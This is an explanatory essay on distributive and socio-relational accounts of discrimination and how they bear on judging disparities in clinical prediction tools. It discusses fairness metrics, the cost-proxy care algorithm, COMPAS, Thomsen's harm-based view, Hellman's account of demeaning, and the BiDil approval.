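# Socio-relational accounts of discrimination and the evaluation of clinical prediction tools

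## What discrimination, equal standing and clinical prediction tools are

A clinical prediction tool is a formula or trained model that turns patient data into a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a measurement that staff use in care. Hospitals use these tools when deciding who gets a scan, a specialist appointment or a place on a support programme. Many work better for some groups of patients than for others. A disparity is a measured difference of this kind that has not yet been judged unjust.

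Whether a disparity wrongs anyone depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. On a distributive account, discrimination is wrong because it deprives people of goods or welfare, or produces unequal shares of them. On a socio-relational account, it is wrong because it makes people relate to one another as superiors and inferiors instead of equals.

The disagreement matters in practice, as in the much-discussed case of a commercial algorithm that a large American hospital system used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm was biased against Black patients. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) explains that the algorithm used the cost of a patient's care in place of the severity of the illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick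 white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Race was not among the inputs, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients.

Someone reviewing this tool for the hospital can show that it understates the needs of Black patients more often than those of white patients. It is harder to say whether those errors wrong the patients and, if they do, whether the wrong lies in the care they lost or in the way the hospital treated them.

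### Discrimination, direct and indirect

In everyday speech, people who call something discriminatory are usually condemning it. Philosophers tend to begin with a more neutral definition, so that they can argue separately about what makes discrimination wrong. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry, something discriminates against a person if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. A bowel screening programme that invites only people over fifty discriminates in this sense against a thirty-five-year-old who would like a test, though most people would call the programme sensible.

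The disadvantage does not have to leave the person worse off overall. In the entry's running example, an employer fires a woman out of dislike for women, and she then finds a better-paid job. She has still lost the first job because she is a woman. There is more dispute about which traits count. On one view, the trait must be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat one another across many parts of life, as race and sex do and eye colour does not. On another view, only the traits of disadvantaged groups qualify. The choice matters to a reviewer. If a tool misses more cancers in men than in women, it may discriminate against men on the first view, but on the second it can do so only if men are a disadvantaged group in the relevant sense.

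Direct discrimination disadvantages people by singling out a trait. For example, a cardiologist might send men with a blocked artery for surgery but send women with the same scan home with tablets because they are women. Indirect discrimination works through a rule that does not mention the trait. If a clinic takes bookings only through a smartphone app and fewer of its older patients own smartphones, the rule shuts more of them out, even though it does not mention age. The care algorithm is also a case of indirect discrimination, because it ranked patients by expected cost, which pushed Black patients down the list.

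On the encyclopedia's account, the difference between the two is whether somebody's representation of the patient as a woman, or as old, is part of what explains the disadvantage. The difference does not depend on intention. The cardiologist may sincerely believe that sex plays no part in the decision and still be acting on an unconscious bias, and the clinic's manager may have chosen the app in order to see fewer old people.

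The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination is hard to apply to trained models. A model that never receives a patient's race may receive a postcode, a first language and a list of past clinics that together reveal it. The entry discusses two philosophers, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, who consider the extreme case in which a proxy picks out all the members of a group and nobody else. They conclude that using such a proxy is neither direct nor indirect discrimination, and call it "non-direct".

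The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson goes further and denies that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. He argues that if every unequal effect counted, a state that failed to raise funding for middle schools would be discriminating against poor pupils, which seems to stretch the word too far. He accepts that laws against unjustified unequal effects can be a good way to reduce inequality. His objection has some force, but accepting it would change little for a reviewer of clinical tools. Most disparities in these tools arise without anyone having a group in mind, and whether they wrong patients is still an open question even if they are not called discrimination.

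### Two pictures of equality

The rival accounts of discrimination rest on two ideas of equality. The more familiar one concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed. Hausman (2014) defines a distributional egalitarian as someone who attaches intrinsic value to a more equal distribution of them. Distributional egalitarians disagree about which benefits should be equal. The candidates that Fourie, Schuppert and Wallimann-Helmer list in *The Nature and Distinctiveness of Social Equality* include political power, human rights, opportunities for welfare and capabilities. Health services researchers usually focus on health and access to care, comparing the average shares of different social groups and expressing concern when one group has less.

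The other idea concerns how people relate to one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) criticised egalitarian philosophers for adopting what she named luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for misfortunes they did not choose but leave them with the results of their choices. One version she criticised would use scientific studies to work out how much of a patient's risk came from faulty genes and how much from, say, a fatty diet, and would reduce public funding for the patient's care according to the share due to diet. Anderson thought it disrespectful for a state to judge its citizens in this way. She wrote that the proper aim of egalitarian justice is "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed", and to build a community in which people stand in relations of equality.

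For Anderson, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and when both take consultation and recognition for granted. Hausman groups her article with Scheffler's *What is Egalitarianism?* (2003) as "relational egalitarianism", a view concerned with respect and with preventing some people from dominating others. Scheffler's *The Practice of Equality* (2014) develops the view as an ideal for certain relationships and argues that justice requires members of a society to relate as equals. Giovanola and Tiribelli have since applied the idea to medical machine learning as the "socio-relational" dimension of fairness.

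Both views start from equal moral standing, which means that every person counts for as much as any other. This rules out ranking people's worth by birth, race, sex or genes, but it does not imply that people are equal in talent or virtue.

The attitude that fits a person's equal standing is recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished from appraisal respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is admiration for someone's qualities, and it comes in degrees. Entwistle, Cribb and Mitchell (2023), in *Tackling disrespect in health care*, give the example of a doctor whom we admire for a commitment to patient safety but not for being unfaithful to a spouse. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to someone's standing as a person when deciding what to do, and nobody has to earn it. Entwistle and colleagues describe patients recovering from a hip fracture or a stroke who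 felt "invisible" while hospital staff talked over them and ignored their worries about discharge. Staff can disregard patients in this way without thinking badly of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) entry says that people can express respect and disrespect through guidelines, rules and institutions as well as face to face. Its examples are laws against torture and the institution of slavery. If people can express disrespect through a guideline, they can also do so through a prediction tool that a hospital adopts and applies to every patient, even though the tool itself has no attitudes.

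Entwistle and colleagues argue that the ideal of equal relations can apply in medicine, even though doctors know more than patients, hold more authority, and often have patients who depend on them completely. They reason that people with different expertise and responsibilities can still have equal moral worth, and that treating people as equals does not mean treating everyone the same.

Relational egalitarians care about distribution. Anderson gives several reasons: a pattern of goods can help to secure equal relations, follow from them, or partly constitute them. In medicine, for example, people who cannot get dialysis cannot work or take part in public life alongside others. If doctors hold one group in low regard, that group's appointments may grow shorter. When a ward admits only one race, excluding everyone else is itself a way of treating them as inferiors, as well as a way of rationing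 beds.

Defenders of the distributive view have a strong reply. If equal relations matter because they make people's lives better, they seem to be one more good, and we should ask how much of it each person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) entry sets out this reply and answers it with the case of a care-home resident whom staff address as if she were a small child. It holds that something is wrong with this treatment even if she cannot recognise it as disrespectful and suffers no ill effects. Many readers will agree, but a distributive theorist can say that the fault lies in the staff's character, or that the practice is bad for residents in general. The entry also warns against making too much of the split, since many philosophers now combine distributive and relational views.

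### Harm and wrong

The care-home case depends on the distinction between harms and wrongs, which discussions of biased algorithms often blur. Diberardino and colleagues take this distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm sets back an interest, meaning something a person has a stake in, while a wrong violates what a person is owed.

Harm and wronging can occur separately. A patient whose healthy tissue is damaged by radiation at the dose a model predicted to be best for their tumour is harmed, but not wronged if the dose was justified. The same is true of a patient who receives a false negative from a cancer test, provided that the people who built and used the test followed the clinical evidence and good practice. Diberardino and colleagues describe a job seeker whom a company's algorithm rejects for belonging to a protected class. The job seeker already disliked the company,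 would have turned down an offer, and happily accepts a job elsewhere, so the rejection wrongs them without setting back their interests.

They also apply the distinction to the care algorithm, and suggest that it may have wronged even Black patients whose care it never affected, because those patients relied on a health system that discriminated against them. A relational account explains this easily, since the system ranked people like them lower whether or not it affected their care. They add that the algorithm also wronged the white patients it favoured, by treating them unjustly. That is harder to accept, because the white patients benefited from a wrong to somebody else, and it is not clear what they were owed and did not get.

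On Feinberg's definition, harm also depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If doctors working alone catch 60 per cent of cases of a disease in every group, and a new tool raises this to 80 per cent for one group and 70 per cent for another, the tool has made neither group worse off. But the second group has gained less, and whether its members have a complaint depends on why.

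Many of the wrongs in this field are pro tanto wrongs, meaning that they count against an act but other reasons can outweigh them. A doctor who breaks a patient's confidence to warn someone in danger may be right to do so, but the breach still counts against the act, and the doctor may owe the patient an explanation. Showing that a tool wrongs patients therefore does not by itself show that the hospital should switch it off.

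### How a prediction tool works

Building a tool starts with records of past patients. Each record holds inputs, such as age, blood results, diagnoses and previous admissions, and an outcome that the developers want the tool to predict. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) uses the usual notation of *x* for a person's inputs, *y* for the outcome or "target label", and *g* for the function that turns inputs into a decision. During training, a computer adjusts the function until its output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The tool then gives each new patient a score, and staff act on scores above a threshold that the hospital picks.

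People make choices at each of these steps. The choice of outcome is often the most consequential, because the records may not include what clinicians care about. Databases record cost, for example, but not whether a patient needs extra care. The choice of inputs also matters, since patients who have seen few doctors have little data for the model to use.

The hospital usually chooses the threshold. Suppose a tool scores the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 0 to 100, and the hospital sends a nurse to any patient who scores 60 or more. Lowering the threshold to 40 will catch more sepsis but also send nurses to more patients who don't have it. Two hospitals can use the same model with different thresholds and end up with different disparities. The action a hospital takes can also create a disparity. For example, a telephone support programme offered only in English will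 do less for some of the patients the tool correctly identifies.

Developers have many statistical tests for unfairness in such a system, and Fish and Stark argue that nearly all of them are distributive. One common test, equalised odds, requires the tool to flag people who have the condition at the same rate in every group, and likewise for people who do not have it. Fish and Stark object that a system can pass such tests while treating everybody equally badly.

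If a prison health service uses a crude triage score for all its prisoners, comparisons between groups of prisoners may show no gap, although the prisoners could reasonably feel that their illnesses count for little. A distributive theorist will answer that the reviewer should have compared prisoners with patients outside prison, which would reveal the gap. That is a fair answer here, but it shows that someone has to choose the comparison group for the test, and so decide who should be equal to whom.

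### The order of the questions

A reviewer does best to start with how large the disparity is, which errors it involves, and how it harms patients. Distributive accounts are strongest on these questions, and the later questions are hard to discuss without the answers.

The next question is whether the tool demeans anyone. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defines demeaning someone as expressing that they are of lesser worth while having the power to put them down by doing so. A tool can do this even when it is equally accurate across groups, so a reviewer who has found no disparity still has to consider the question.

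The reviewer then asks whether the people who built, bought and kept the tool discounted some patients' interests, for instance by never checking how it performed for those patients. The evidence concerns their decisions, and is found more in meeting notes and validation plans than in the model.

The last question is whether the tool helps keep a group in a lower position in society. It takes the longest to answer because one tool's contribution may be tiny, and the pattern it adds to may include housing, schooling and work as well as medicine.

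## Measuring a disparity and judging it by its effects

A tool can perform equally well for two groups on one measure and very differently on another, so a reviewer must decide what to count before measuring a disparity. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to examine photographs of suspicious moles. Dermatologists biopsy every patient the tool flags and send the rest home. A tool that works badly can harm patients in several ways, and each of the common measures tracks a different harm.

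### What each measure counts

Sensitivity is the share of patients with skin cancer whom the tool flags. If it is lower in one group, a larger share of that group's patients with cancer go home undiagnosed. Specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom the tool clears. If it is lower in one group, a larger share of that group's patients without cancer have a needless biopsy, which leaves a scar and perhaps causes a fortnight of worry.

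Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the disease. When it is low, many flags are false alarms. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, describe the resulting "alert fatigue", in which clinicians see so many false alarms that they begin to ignore real warnings. If the value is low in only one group, dermatologists may learn to doubt the flags for that group. Some of its patients will then miss a biopsy they needed, even though the tool flagged them correctly.

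A tool that gives percentage risks is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20 per cent risk go on to develop the disease. Chakradeo and colleagues cite a diabetes score, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, that underestimated the risk of Black people and overestimated that of white people. Doctors who start preventive treatment at a fixed score would therefore miss some Black patients who need it and treat some white patients who do not.

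Equal allocation, which statisticians call statistical or demographic parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of every group. A gap in flagging rates matters most when a flag brings something scarce, such as a place on a support programme. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, describe equal allocation as probably the most common notion of fairness and the least rigorous, because it does not account for how many people in each group are ill.

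### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose the hospital tests its tool on two groups of 1,000 patients each. Twenty per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have skin cancer. The tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 200 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Cancers missed | 40 | 20 |
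| Patients without cancer | 800 | 900 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| All patients flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240 (66.7%) | 80 of 170 (47.1%) |

A patient with cancer has the same chance of a flag in either group, and so does a patient without it. Yet two flags in three are correct in group A, and fewer than half are correct in group B. The reason is visible in the formula for positive predictive value:

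PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. If a tool catches at least some cases and has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, its positive predictive value will therefore differ between them unless the disease is equally common in both or the tool never raises a false alarm.

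The hospital could equalise the predictive values by requiring a higher score to flag anyone in group B. Suppose the tool then flags 60 of that group's cancers and 30 of its healthy patients. Two in three flags are now correct, as in group A. But sensitivity in group B has fallen to 60 per cent, so the tool misses 20 more cancers, while 60 fewer healthy patients have a biopsy.

Equal allocation does worse. To flag 24 per cent of group B, the hospital would have to send 70 more people from the group for biopsy. Only 20 undetected cancers remain in the group, so at least 50 of those biopsies would find no cancer. Even a perfect tool would fail to meet this criterion, because it would flag 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other.

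This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry recounts the dispute. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. But defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both findings were correct, and computer scientists soon proved that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no tool can be equal in both respects when the groups reoffend at different rates.

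The calculation assumes that the record of who is ill is accurate, but it may not be. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors diagnose more breast and thyroid cancer in affluent communities partly because they look harder for it there. If group B's prevalence is low because doctors look less hard for cancer in that group, the tool's sensitivity there would be lower than it appears. Suppose 30 members of the group whom the tool cleared have undiagnosed cancer. Then the tool has caught 80 cancers out of 130, or 62 per cent.

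The hospital's own records will tend not to show this. The hospital can easily count needless biopsies, but it doesn't biopsy the patients the tool clears, so it learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back. Sensitivity is also hard to measure in small groups. If a test includes only 100 members of group B, about ten will have cancer, and one extra missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

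### Choosing a measure

Since the measures conflict, a reviewer has to decide which gaps matter most, and the best guide is what happens to a patient after each kind of error. For the mole tool, missed cancers should come first, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a needless biopsy usually leaves only a scar. Positive predictive value matters more when busy staff respond to alerts all day, and calibration matters more when doctors discuss a percentage with the patient. Where places are scarce, the useful comparison is between equally ill patients, and the care algorithm described earlier failed Black patients on that comparison.

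Paulus and Kent suggest narrowing the choice further by separating polar predictions from non-polar ones. A prediction is polar when patients would always prefer a score at one end. People waiting for an organ want a high ranking, and parents want a low score on a screen for child abuse. A prediction is non-polar when patient and doctor share an interest in accuracy, as when deciding whether a mole needs a biopsy. They hold that fairness is at issue only in polar decisions, where people's claims compete, and they treat poor performance for one group in other decisions as a separate problem of bias.

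The distinction is helpful, but it makes the non-polar cases look easier than they are. Every patient with a mole wants an accurate answer, but patients' claims still compete when the hospital decides whose moles to photograph to train the tool, because money spent on one group cannot be spent on another.

Brian Hedden, whose argument the encyclopedia entry discusses, holds that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. That is a good reason to want calibration, but a calibrated tool can still be useless to one group. For example, a tool might give every member of group B a 10 per cent risk of cancer. The score is calibrated for the group if 10 per cent of its members do have cancer. But if the hospital takes biopsies only above 15 per cent, it will miss all 100 members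 who have cancer.

Hellman looks at the ratio of false alarms to missed cases, which may reveal how the people behind a tool weighed one error against the other. In the mole example, the ratio is 2 to 1 in group A and 4.5 to 1 in group B. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from prevalence. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfair in itself. A gap in any of the other measures likewise shows a reviewer where to look, but judging it morally requires a further premise about why the gap matters.

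### The harm-based account

The simplest premise is that errors hurt people, and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has built a general account of discrimination on it. His *Private Discrimination* holds that discrimination is bad because of its bad consequences, which are worse when they fall on people who are worse off. His later book, *Born Free and Equal*, says that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation without it. Slavny and Parr's *Harmless Discrimination* (2015) rejects the view as stated in that later book.

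Giving extra weight to the worse off makes the account prioritarian. Suppose the hospital can pay for only one of two improvements to its tool. One would find ten more melanomas among prosperous patients, and the other would find nine more among patients who are poor and already in bad health. Someone who added up benefits would choose the first, while a prioritarian could well choose the second. Prioritarians do not agree on how much extra weight the worse off should get, so the reviewer has to make that judgement and defend it.

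This account suits clinical tools because it does not require anyone to have meant harm. It also considers how serious the harm is, so a tool that misses cancers is a more serious matter than one that schedules appointments clumsily. And it can explain why some gaps trouble people more than others. Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, imagine an algorithm that is less accurate for golf players. They suggest that this would be a flaw in the model but not necessarily a moral wrong, since playing golf lacks the moral relevance of race or gender. A prioritarian can reach a similar verdict without a list of special traits, because golfers as a group are seldom among the worst off, even though a misdiagnosed golfer suffers as much as anyone else.

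Thomsen applies the same idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*. Thomsen argues that a system that indirectly disadvantages a group is pro tanto morally bad when, and because, it causes harm.

### The levelling-down objection

Thomsen's main argument is that equal results on a statistical measure have no moral value of their own. Thomsen adapts it from the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, Parfit reasoned, then making the better off worse off, with no gain to anyone, should be an improvement in at least one respect, which he found hard to believe.

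In one of Thomsen's cases, a hospital's tool separates malignant from benign tumours with 99 per cent accuracy for a majority group and 95 per cent for a minority. Nobody can improve its accuracy for the minority, so the only way to equalise the two is to misdiagnose four more majority patients in every hundred, which would help no minority patient. Thomsen concludes that there is no reason to do this, and therefore that unequal accuracy cannot be what makes a system bad.

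In another case, untreated tumours kill majority patients but only make minority patients ill. The tool produces more false alarms among majority patients and more missed tumours among minority patients. The hospital could even out the mix of errors between the groups by adjusting the tool to produce fewer false alarms and more missed tumours among majority patients, but more people would die.

Binns (2017) gives an example from criminal justice in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. If men reoffend more often than women, requiring a tool to label the same proportion of men and women high-risk could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

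Some egalitarians accept the consequence Parfit found absurd, that levelling down makes things better in one respect because it makes them more equal. They say it is still usually wrong because it makes things so much worse in other respects. Thomsen replies that this defence does little to support statistical parity, because egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and an accuracy rate is a poor guide to that. Parity measures are also symmetrical, so they improve equally whether a disadvantaged group catches up or a disadvantaged group that happened to be ahead on the measure falls back.

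The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks parity is worth having whatever the consequences. It has less force in an ordinary review, because it depends on the assumption that nobody can improve the tool for the group it serves worse. Thomsen addresses this assumption by distinguishing three situations, according to what the developers could have done. If they could have raised accuracy for the minority without lowering it for the majority, the shortfall plainly harms minority patients. If they could not have raised it at all, the tool's unequal treatment does not harm those patients in this respect, since no available alternative would have spared them the errors. In the intermediate situation, they could have raised it only by giving up some accuracy for the majority.

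Much then depends on which alternatives count as available. Developers who have too few photographs of dark skin may be right that they cannot improve the tool this month, but the hospital could have spent the previous two years collecting more. People who consider that longer period will say the errors were avoidable. The same question arises for a retinal screening tool in Singapore that works less well for a minority. Grote and Keeling note that collecting more data would also burden the patients whose records are scarce, because they would have to give up more of their privacy. A harm theorist can count both the errors and the loss of privacy.

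### When someone has to lose

The harm-based account faces a further problem when places are scarce. Thomsen's example is a university that admits the 100 applicants a system ranks highest, and the same applies to a hospital programme with 100 places. Retraining the system changes who gets the places but not how many people go without. The ranking therefore seems to add no harm, even when nearly all of those who go without belong to a minority. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection.

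Thomsen answers that the same loss harms some people more than others. A patient with savings who misses a place on a support programme can pay a private nurse, while a patient without savings may end up in the emergency department. Members of groups that have suffered discrimination more often lack savings, so a ranking that shifts losses onto them increases the total harm. Lippert-Rasmussen's priority for the worse off would give that harm still more moral weight.

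Unequal treatment can also harm people a hospital never assessed. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses a good diagnostic system for majority patients and flips a coin for minority patients. If this became known, members of the minority would reasonably feel neglected and humiliated. Some would stop trusting the hospital, and some outsiders would take the practice as evidence that the minority matters less. A harm theorist can count these effects, so the harm-based account covers much of what relational egalitarians care about, including stigma and loss of standing, provided that somebody is worse off as a result.

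If the same error does more harm in one group, minimising harm will often mean treating the groups differently, for example by setting a lower threshold for the group in which a missed tumour is more dangerous. This may surprise reviewers who assume that the fairest tool ignores group membership. Thomsen accepts that groups may need to be treated differently, and that developers will rarely know enough to minimise harm exactly. Thomsen does not claim that harm is the only thing that can make an unequal system bad.

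### Discrimination that harms nobody

If harm is what makes discrimination wrong, then discrimination that leaves its victim better off should not be wrong. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's running example, a woman loses her job because of her sex and ends up in a better-paid one, and hardly anyone would say that the employer did nothing wrong.

Harm theorists can reply that the dismissal was wrong given what the employer knew, because the employer had no reason to expect her to do better and could reasonably have foreseen that she would do worse. They can also reply that her dismissal adds to a practice that harms women in general, even if it did not harm her. Lippert-Rasmussen also considers changing the comparison, so that a reviewer asks how she would have fared if nobody had discriminated against her from then on, rather than if this employer had kept her. If sexism had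 also held down the salaries open to her, she might have earned still more in that world than in her new job. Finally, losing the first job was still a setback to one part of her life, which the encyclopedia's entry calls a local disadvantage, even if she ended up better off overall.

Together these replies deal well with the dismissal, so Slavny and Parr construct cases to which none of them applies. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, does not want to be near students with dark skin. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she arranges extra places at Oxford for everyone she rejects. The applicants like both universities equally, nobody else loses a place, and Helen hides what she is doing so well that it encourages no one else to discriminate. In another version, she rejects nobody but gives the dark-skinned applicants the additional option of Oxford, hoping they will take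 it. These applicants do not lose even a place at Cambridge. Slavny and Parr also describe a man who votes against hiring a candidate because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

A harm theorist might say that each of these people suffers an affront to her dignity, and that this is a harm whether or not she ever learns of it. Slavny and Parr answer that this reply makes the theory trivial, because almost anything that could make an act wrong would then count as a harm. The harm theorist can instead accept that Helen and the voter have bad characters but do nothing wrong. Richard Arneson defends a reply like this with the example of someone who angrily sticks pins in a Justin Bieber doll, knowing that this cannot affect the singer. The person may be acting stupidly, but it is hard to call the act wrong.

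Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees about the doll. He holds that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if the act has some probability of affecting its target, though the effect need not be harmful. In his example, a law firm's hiring committee does not want Hispanic colleagues, so it accepts the application of Marta, a Hispanic lawyer, but secretly arranges a better offer from the firm she likes most. Marta is delighted. Parr thinks the committee has still wronged her, because it changed the course of her career on the basis of her ethnicity. The disagreement is about whether an act that benefits someone can wrong her because of the reasons behind it. Many people will agree with Parr about Marta, though some will feel that she has little to complain of.

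These cases matter less for clinical tools than they first appear to, because they all involve a person acting from prejudice, and few developers resemble Helen. A closer medical parallel would be a tool that fails to recommend a heart drug to women because its developers trained it almost entirely on men. Regulators later withdraw the drug as dangerous, so the women were lucky not to have been recommended it. The harm theorist can still object to the tool, because nobody could have foreseen the danger, and on the evidence available at the time the tool was depriving women of a useful treatment.

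Slavny and Parr's other criticism is harder for the harm theorist to answer. They argue that even when discrimination harms people, the harm may not fully explain why it is wrong. If Helen rejected applicants without finding them another place, her act would be worse, but it would still be wrong for the original reason too. The same could be true of the heart drug. If its developers left women out because they thought women's hearts did not much matter, that disrespect is a rival explanation of the wrong. A reviewer cannot tell from error rates which explanation is right.

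### What clinical fairness studies measure

On the harm-based account, a reviewer needs to know how a tool's errors affected patients. Published research on fairness in clinical AI rarely provides this information. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases up to September 2024 and examined 467 studies, all of which relied on retrospective data. Researchers can compare a tool's errors in existing records, but they cannot follow new patients to find out whether a missed diagnosis delayed treatment or a doctor caught the mistake.

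Liu and colleagues found that 435 of the studies, or 93 per cent, used measures of group fairness. Of these, 346 compared performance, such as sensitivity or overall accuracy, and 134 compared the share of each group that received a positive prediction. Only 14 examined calibration, although doctors rely on it whenever they tell a patient what a risk score means. Twenty studies tested whether similar individuals received similar results. Another 18 examined how resources were distributed, mainly computing and data shared between institutions and seldom physical resources such as vaccines.

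The studies also compared a narrow range of groups. Just over half looked at race or ethnicity, about half at sex or gender, and 30 per cent at age. Attributes such as language and education appeared less often. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets, which makes their results easier to check but limits them to patients whose records are public. Clinicians took part in 33 studies. Some fields had hardly any fairness research. The review found one fairness study in oral health, although an earlier review had counted around 200 studies of AI in that field.

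Of the 467 studies, 200 identified bias without offering a way to reduce it. Most of the other 267 changed how developers trained the model. Only 31 adjusted the model's output afterwards, usually by setting different thresholds for different groups, which is the easiest remedy for a hospital to apply to a tool it has bought. Few studies changed the care around the tool, but Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could offer an extra test or an earlier appointment to patients whom a tool tends to underdiagnose.

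Simpler tools in everyday use may have had even less scrutiny. Chakradeo and colleagues worked through two examples with clinicians, including the charts that Danish hospitals use to judge whether a fetus is growing normally. The charts use Scandinavian pregnancies as the standard, and their developers did not define or evaluate fairness. Babies of Southeast Asian descent are often naturally smaller, so staff may classify a healthy fetus as too small and order extra scans that worry the parents. Staff may also classify a fetus that is large for this group as normal and so fail to refer the mother for a diabetes test, although Southeast Asian women are more likely to develop diabetes in pregnancy.

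The same chart can therefore cause false alarms and missed cases in the same group of women. Clinicians accept the extra monitoring because it lowers the risk that a baby will die. They may well be right to accept it, but that does not justify the missed diabetes tests, which a separate reference chart or a different referral rule might prevent.

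## Asking whether a tool demeans patients

Prisons in apartheid South Africa gave long trousers to white and Asian prisoners and shorts to Black prisoners. In the British upper-class tradition that colonists brought, small boys wore shorts and men did not, so dressing Black men in shorts treated them as children. A harm theorist might struggle to find anything the Black prisoners lost, because shorts suit the climate. Deborah Hellman took the example from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, and *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (Reinhardt, 2024) retells it when applying her account to algorithms.

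The prisoners' complaint concerns what the rule expressed about them, and no measure of accuracy would reveal it.

### The two conditions

In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman (2008) argues that drawing a distinction among people is wrong when it demeans any of those it affects. Her two conditions for demeaning someone are expressing that they have lesser worth and having the power to put them down, and one can be met without the other.

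The Wilson Center's *Book Launch—When Is Discrimination Wrong?* reports that Hellman compared spitting on a homeless person with spitting on the dean of her university, and thought that only the first would be demeaning. Spitting conventionally expresses contempt in both cases, but a law professor has power over a homeless person and none over her dean. The dean would be seriously insulted but would not lose any standing.

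What an act expresses depends on convention and context. According to Stephen Kershnar's review, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman interprets an act by considering the speaker, the words and the setting. She thinks the correct interpretation is the one people would reach if they were ideally placed to know the facts. On this view, everyone in a society can be wrong about what one of its customs expresses.

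On Hellman's account, a hospital can demean patients without intending to. A clinic might still post married women's test results to their husbands because nobody has rewritten the letter template since 1965. The clinic treats these women as though their husbands should supervise them, even if no one on the staff believes this. Hellman thinks an intention is a fact about the person who draws a distinction, while the wrong lies in how that person treats others.

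A distinction can also be demeaning without hurting anyone's feelings. Some of the wives may have grown up with the practice and find it natural. Reinhardt points out that people can absorb a demeaning distinction so thoroughly that they no longer see anything wrong with it. Hurt feelings don't prove that a distinction is demeaning, since a patient who takes offence may have misunderstood what the clinic was doing.

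Hellman also distinguishes demeaning people from classifying them inaccurately. She thinks a classification that predicts badly may be stupid and wasteful without wronging anyone. The central question about race-adjusted formulas is whether an accurate classification can demean people.

### A heart drug for Black patients

One of the cases Hellman uses to introduce the problem is BiDil, a heart failure drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 2005 for use in Black patients. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* notes that BiDil is still the only drug the agency has approved for a single race.

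BiDil combines two older generic drugs in a single pill. According to Scientific American's *Race in a Bottle*, doctors had already been prescribing both for heart failure for over ten years, whatever the patient's race. The main evidence for BiDil was a trial in 1,050 Black patients with moderate to advanced heart failure, half of whom took BiDil and half a placebo. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Heart Failure Drug for Use in Black Patients* reported that after three years 32 patients had died in the BiDil group (about 6 per cent) and 54 in the placebo group (about 10 per cent).

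The trial gave doctors a good reason to prescribe BiDil to Black patients, but it could not show that the drug worked better for them than for other patients, because it enrolled only Black patients. *BiDil for heart failure in black patients* (2007), which sets out the FDA's perspective, lists this limitation among the criticisms of the approval. Critics also suspected that a race-based approval was a commercial ploy to avoid a longer and more expensive evaluation.

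On Hellman's account, whether the approval demeaned Black patients depends on what it expressed and whether the FDA had power over them, which it clearly did. The deaths BiDil prevented and the company's motives don't settle the question. Black Americans disagreed about what the approval expressed. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, in *Is Race-Based Medicine Good for Us?*, reports that the Association of Black Cardiologists co-sponsored the trial and that the National Medical Association, which represents Black doctors, supported approval. Others feared that the drug would reinforce the belief that races are biologically distinct. When an advisory committee recommended BiDil only for people who identify as Black, some African American medical groups condemned the decision, according to BioCentury's *'Race as a surrogate'* (2005).

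Both sides could appeal to history. A columnist in American Medical News (2005) praised the approval because minority patients received worse care than others even when they had equal access to services. On this view, running a trial devoted to Black patients was a way of saying that their deaths mattered. But doctors had also used supposed racial differences to justify treating Black people as inferior, so others could see a drug for one race as repeating that insult.

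The better complaint about the approval is that it presented Black patients as a biologically separate kind of patient on evidence that could not show this. It can hardly have expressed that they did not matter, since it offered them a treatment. Whether presenting them as separate also implied that they were lesser depends on how strongly the older history still shaped how Americans understood race in 2005.

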